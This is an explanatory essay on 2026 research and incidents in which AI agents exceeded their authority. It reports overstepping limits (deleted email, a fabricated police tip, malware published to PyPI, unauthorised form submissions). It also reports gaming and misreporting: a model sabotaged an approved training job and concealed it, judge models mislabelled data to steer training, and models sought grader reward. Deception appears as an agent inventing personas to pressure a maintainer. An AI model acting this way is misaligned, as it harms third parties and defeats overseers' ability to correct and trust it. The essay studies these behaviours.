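*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of models from several developers in a simulated workplace. The model acted as a research agent at an AI company. It began with only a short log of earlier events, and learned from old messages that it had objected to a planned training experiment and that the project lead had overruled it. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro acted on that objection by replacing a file that a later training job would read, so the job finished normally without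 making the change the team had approved. The model then reported success, and admitted what it had done only when the project lead asked direct questions.

The simulation supplied the old messages, so Gemini was not responding to its own earlier outputs, though a real agent could have written such messages in an earlier session. Gemini intervened without permission in 19 of 20 runs of this scenario and concealed the intervention in 11 of them.

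A test that begins every conversation with empty notes will miss any effect that depends on notes from earlier conversations. Testers therefore need to examine the whole system, including its notes and files, over several sessions.

### How often agents exceed their authority

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents do things their users have not authorised. The researchers, mostly at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon, collected 44 real cases from news reports, forums and other public sources, and expanded them into 286 tasks.

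Each task has an "authorization contract" that lists the user's instruction, the criteria for completing it and the acts the user has not authorized. In one task, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult an online forum. The agent may read the forum but not post from the user's account. In one run, the agent posted a reply containing sensitive code and then gave the user the correct fix, so it completed the task by exceeding its authority.

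The test environment leaves both the authorised and the unauthorised route open, so access and capability are established in advance. The contract specifies what the user intended. Zhang and colleagues ran each of the 286 tasks with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort, in three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), for a total of 6,864 runs.

Agents acted outside their authority in 19.2% of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, reasoning effort and harness. Overall, the rate was almost the same at low effort (19.3%) as at high effort (19.1%). It was also about 19% among the runs in which the agent completed its task (1,209 of 6,327).

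Two comparisons bear on why the agents took unauthorised actions. In 91 pairs of tasks, the researchers varied whether the unauthorised act would directly harm someone's safety or privacy. Agents did it in 17.9% of runs when it would and 20.8% when it wouldn't, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If agents had overstepped in order to cause harm, they should have done so more often in the harmful versions. In 87 other pairs, the researchers compared malicious instructions planted in the agent's surroundings with ordinary pressures of work. Unauthorised acts were more common under the ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under the malicious instructions (17.6%). Most of the behaviour therefore looks like excess initiative or error, although the study did not test the agents' aims.

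The tasks grew out of cases in which an agent had already overstepped, so the 19.2% figure is not an estimate for everyday use. It could also be too low for these tasks, since the judges counted only the acts listed in each contract. The judges were language models, but a person who checked 100 runs agreed with them on 97.

*BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that arrange healthcare for patients, helps distinguish errors from deliberate shortcuts. Among runs that achieved every required outcome, the agent took 80 steps when it broke a permission rule and 56 when it kept to the rules. When the same model attempted the same task more than once, the rule-breaking run was usually longer. This suggests error, since an agent that broke rules to save effort should have finished sooner.

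Knowing the rule didn't help these agents much. They broke a permission rule in 29% of runs in which they had read the instructions on consent, and in 39% of runs in which they had not. Some booked care without asking the patient. They seem to have failed to apply a rule they had read.

### Deleted email and a false police tip

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her real email account. She asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete, but not to act until she told it to. It started deleting messages and continued after she told it to stop, so she ran to her computer to shut it down. The same set-up had worked for weeks on a smaller test inbox. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that the agent seems to have lost her instruction to wait when it condensed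 the larger inbox to fit the model's working memory.

If so, this was an error. When Yue asked the agent whether it remembered the rule, it said yes and that it had violated the rule. This is weak evidence that the rule was still in its memory when it acted, because her question had just restated it. If the agent still had the rule, the deletions were excess initiative. Either way, nothing in the account suggests that the agent had any purpose beyond clearing the inbox.

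A related case is more clearly a side effect. SmarterArticles describes an example from a study led by Yubin Qu of Griffith University. A user asked a coding agent to clean up some files, and the agent deleted everything it found, including the only copy of a file of passwords for a working system. It would presumably have deleted the file whatever was in it, so locking people out of the system played no part in why it acted.

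An Anthropic model sent the police tip during a test in which it interacted with randomly selected websites. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that in July the model reached a public site for information about unsolved killings and submitted a fabricated tip. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) identifies the model as Claude Haiku 4.5. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description, and it left the name and contact fields blank. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October. The police criticised the delay.

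Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of unintended action: models submitted sensitive forms on real websites, ran commands on a server, reached restricted data, and evaded limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) reports that in one of these cases an agent submitted a federal form after being explicitly told not to, so that action was clearly unintended. The false murder tip to police is less clear, because the task invited the model to use websites, but nobody had asked for false testimony.

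The tip is best described as excess initiative. It could have misled detectives, but there is no evidence that the model wrote it to mislead them. An experimenter could test this by giving the same model a range of forms, some about murders and some about lost umbrellas. If it invented plausible answers for all of them, the murder investigation would have played no part in its behaviour, and any police time it wasted would be a side effect.

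An angry blog post by an agent is harder to classify as reactive or proactive. The agent, running on OpenClaw, submitted code to an open-source project, and a maintainer rejected it because an AI had written it. The agent then looked up the maintainer and published a post accusing him of discrimination. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes the post as retaliation, while Lynch and colleagues say the agent was trying to coerce the maintainer into reversing the decision. Retaliation would be only a reaction to the rejection, whereas coercion would be an attempt to shape a later choice. Testing whether the agent would still publish if the maintainer had no power to change the decision would help settle which it was.

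### Cybersecurity tests that reached real people

The most serious incidents of the year occurred while developers and testers were measuring how well models can attack computer systems. In four incidents at Anthropic, models gained access to real organisations' systems during exercises. The models' instructions wrongly said that they had no internet access. In July, Anthropic said that in the first three incidents the models had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise, which would make those incidents errors.

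By September, Anthropic had changed its assessment. Its researchers reran the models from chosen points in the incidents, after editing the evidence to see whether their actions changed. The results differed between models:

- Claude Mythos 5 had published malicious software in PyPI, a public library of programs, and 15 systems had installed it. It repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. Stronger evidence that they were real made it more likely to mention possible harm but had little effect on what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
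- Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it, the model attacked much less often.

Opus 4.7's behaviour is closer to an error, because correcting its assumption about authority often corrected the behaviour. Mythos 5 sought access to other systems, and it did so in much the same way whether or not they belonged to real people. The harm to the owners was a side effect under the definition of goal-directed influence. Side effects can still be serious, and Anthropic calls Mythos 5's conduct reckless.

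The fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, again looks more like error. SecurityWeek reports that the model treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning and raised the possibility that they belonged to someone else in only 1%. Anthropic found no sign in any of the incidents that a model had goals beyond its assigned task.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. It deliberately gave them internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to prevent misuse. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, in 1 of its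 35 runs.

In the worst sequence, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it altered its earlier messages to look harmless. The maintainer refused. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considers this the clearest case it has seen of an agent acting against a real person in a sustained, potentially deceptive way without being specifically asked to.

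The invented people had no use except to influence the maintainer, so the agent was almost certainly trying to get approval. It sought approval to complete the challenge. But the attempt failed, so the incident did not show that the agent could bring about the change.

Another agent left public messages inviting others on the same challenge to work with it, along with accounts and instructions for them to use. Later agents found and used these. This agent did change its environment, and the change affected what other agents could do next, much as the crumbs did for Steels's rock-collecting robots. Those robots dropped crumbs by a fixed rule, whereas this agent addressed its messages to the agents it expected to read them, which suggests that it meant to affect what they did. The 10 runs were therefore also not independent, because one run's outputs became inputs to others.

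The software developer Simon Willison called the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given open internet access and disabled filters. Those conditions explain how the agents could reach real people, but 112 runs under the same conditions involved no such acts. AISI acknowledges that it never told the agents to leave real people alone, and that faulty instructions in some runs led agents to believe the challenge had no permitted solution. But agents also misbehaved in other runs where they had what they needed.

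| Case | Did the change happen? | Did the system aim at it? | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue's email | Yes | No sign of a purpose beyond clearing the inbox | Error |
| Police tip | Unknown | No evidence | Excess initiative |
| Post about the maintainer | Not shown | Disputed | Excess initiative or attempted shaping |
| Invented supporters | No | Very probably, as a means | Attempted shaping |
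| Software in PyPI | Yes | Very probably, as a means | Environment-shaping |
| Accounts left for other agents | Yes | Probably, as a means | Environment-shaping |

Only the last two rows show both a change that happened and good evidence that the agent was aiming for it, and in both the agent was still working on the task people had given it. Even in these cases, the evidence of aim comes from reading what the agents did. Anthropic's researchers varied whether the victims seemed real, but not whether anyone would install the software.

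### Changing what a model expects its answer to do

In another experiment, Lynch and colleagues did vary the effect itself. They asked models to act as judges for a training process. Each judge read a record of another model refusing an instruction for ethical reasons, such as a request to help with mass surveillance, and had to label it "compliant" or "non-compliant". The correct label was always "non-compliant".

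The records stayed the same while the researchers changed one statement about how the labels would be used. In the standard version, "non-compliant" records would teach future models not to behave that way, so an honest label would discourage refusals. In the reversed version, "compliant" records would serve as the bad examples. Each judge gave 90 answers in each version:

| Judge | Wrong labels, standard version | Wrong labels, reversed version |
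|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 3.3% |

The judges gave different labels depending on how the label would affect later models, which is what the third finding requires. In their written reasoning, some acknowledged that "non-compliant" was the literal answer but rejected it because of what it would teach later models.

The researchers let the judges decline to answer, in case they had given wrong labels only because neither label was acceptable. Under the standard version, the Claude judges then declined most of the time, but still gave the wrong label in 4.4% to 26.7% of answers, depending on the model. Under the reversed version, at most 3.3% of answers had the wrong label. A stricter definition of "compliant" also cut Mythos Preview's wrong labels from 85.6% to 6.7%, although the model then gave no usable label about three-quarters of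 the time.

Models from other developers mislabelled far less often, at rates of 1.1% to 14.4% in the standard version. This doesn't show that they are better judges in general, because the researchers selected records of a Claude model refusing on grounds that Claude models tend to prioritize, and didn't search as hard for topics that might lead the other models to mislabel.

The experiment shows what the model aimed to do, but not that it had the access or capability to do it. No label reached a real training process. The statement about training was also in the prompt, where a model could disbelieve it or recognise it as part of a test.

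### The instilled-belief experiment

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained the consequence into the model instead of stating it in the prompt. They wanted to know whether models learn to aim for high marks from their grader, the automated process that scores their answers during training. Good behaviour can't settle this, because when the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that aims to follow the developer's wishes and one that aims only for a high score will act alike.

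Their method separates the two:

1. Make two copies of a model.
2. Train one copy on invented documents which imply that the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. Train the other on documents that imply the reverse.
3. Give both copies a task that they can complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.
4. Compare how often they break it.

The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a capability-focused training run that included no safety training. An earlier version broke its promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

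This comes closer than any of the incidents to testing what the model is aiming for. A model trying to get a high score should break the promise more often when the grader rewards breaking it than when the grader doesn't. A model that ignored the grader would lack that reason to change, and would have a reason to follow the leadership, whose supposed preference moved in the opposite direction. The direction of the change therefore shows whose approval mattered more.

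Reading so many documents about honesty might make any model more honest, and in the earlier version both sets of documents did reduce promise-breaking. Comparing two copies also largely cancels out this effect, since both read about honesty.

To check whether the later version was simply better at absorbing what it read, the researchers ran 14 tests using harmless coding habits, such as using double quotation marks. As training went on, the models increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or developers. When the documents described conflicting preferences between two parties other than the grader, the models' behaviour changed comparatively little. A general improvement at absorbing documents should have affected both comparisons.

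The method also gave the expected result on a version of gpt-oss-120b, an openly available model, that had learned to cheat on tests. Højmark and colleagues did not train this version themselves. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

The model in Højmark and colleagues' experiment tries to get a good verdict from a grader that it leaves unchanged. They did not set out to test whether a model shapes its environment, but a similar design could test this directly. One copy of a model could learn that its later sessions will read the notes it leaves, and another copy could learn that its notes are deleted every night. If only the first copy left notes that could steer later sessions, that would be evidence that it left them in order to steer those sessions. The researchers would still have to check that the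 notes worked and that nobody had asked for them.

### Objections and replies

Researchers who search for bad behaviour tend to find it. Lynch and colleagues tried many scenarios, adjusted them against particular models and reported the ones that produced failures, so their failure rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, as they acknowledge. A single well-documented case is still enough to show that a behaviour is possible, whereas failing to find one is much weaker evidence that it isn't. Ten of the models in the sabotage scenario never hid an intervention in 20 runs each, but a model that hides interventions in 14% of runs has about a 5% chance of hiding none in 20. Anthropic likewise admits that its pre-release tests did not reveal how severely Mythos 5 would misbehave.

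A more awkward objection is that models may recognise tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro remarked that the sabotage scenario might be an evaluation in 12 of 20 runs. It hid its interference in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8, which is too few runs to show whether suspicion affected its behaviour. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, a model read about a conflict between users and a grader and said that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. Its apparent loyalty to users would then be evidence that it was aiming at the score. This is one reason the researchers trained beliefs into their models, although a model may still suspect a test from the task itself.

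Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse, since it may think its actions have no real consequences. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, in which Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, misbehaved about 30% of the time, and only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so the test doesn't show what they would do in a real system. Rerunning the record of a real incident with edited evidence avoids some of this difficulty, but it is possible only after an incident has happened.

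Serious incidents seem to be very rare. Anthropic scanned about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no cases as severe as the four it already knew about. But a low rate can still matter for systems that many people use. If agents carried out 100 million tasks a day and one in a million ended in a serious unauthorised act, there would be 100 such acts every day, yet a tester who ran 10,000 trials would have only about a 1% chance of seeing one. Counting acts can also understate their effect when outputs persist, because many later agents can use a single set of abandoned accounts.

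An agent that did nothing beyond its literal instructions would be of little use, and some unauthorised acts even look admirable. In one of Lynch and colleagues' scenarios, a company founder had GPT-5.5 send investors a misleading notice about how much money the company had left. In one run, the model later found evidence of a hidden payment to the founder and warned the investors, although he had told it to stop acting. Lynch and colleagues think it should have refused to help any further instead. The warning could not be undone, and if the model had misread the accounts, it could have done great harm to an innocent person.

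Agents can take initiative without exceeding their authority if they propose an action and wait for an answer. In Zhang and colleagues' study, agents asked the user something before finishing in about 32% of runs. They exceeded their authority in 14.0% of these runs, compared with 21.6% of the rest. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task, but it may partly reflect which situations prompt an agent to ask.

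The simulated user also answered every question and refused every unauthorised proposal. Real people are sometimes unavailable, and if an agent asks for permission fifty times a day, they may start approving requests without reading them. Designers therefore have to decide which acts an agent should ask about, and there is more reason to ask before deleting someone's email than before sorting it into folders.
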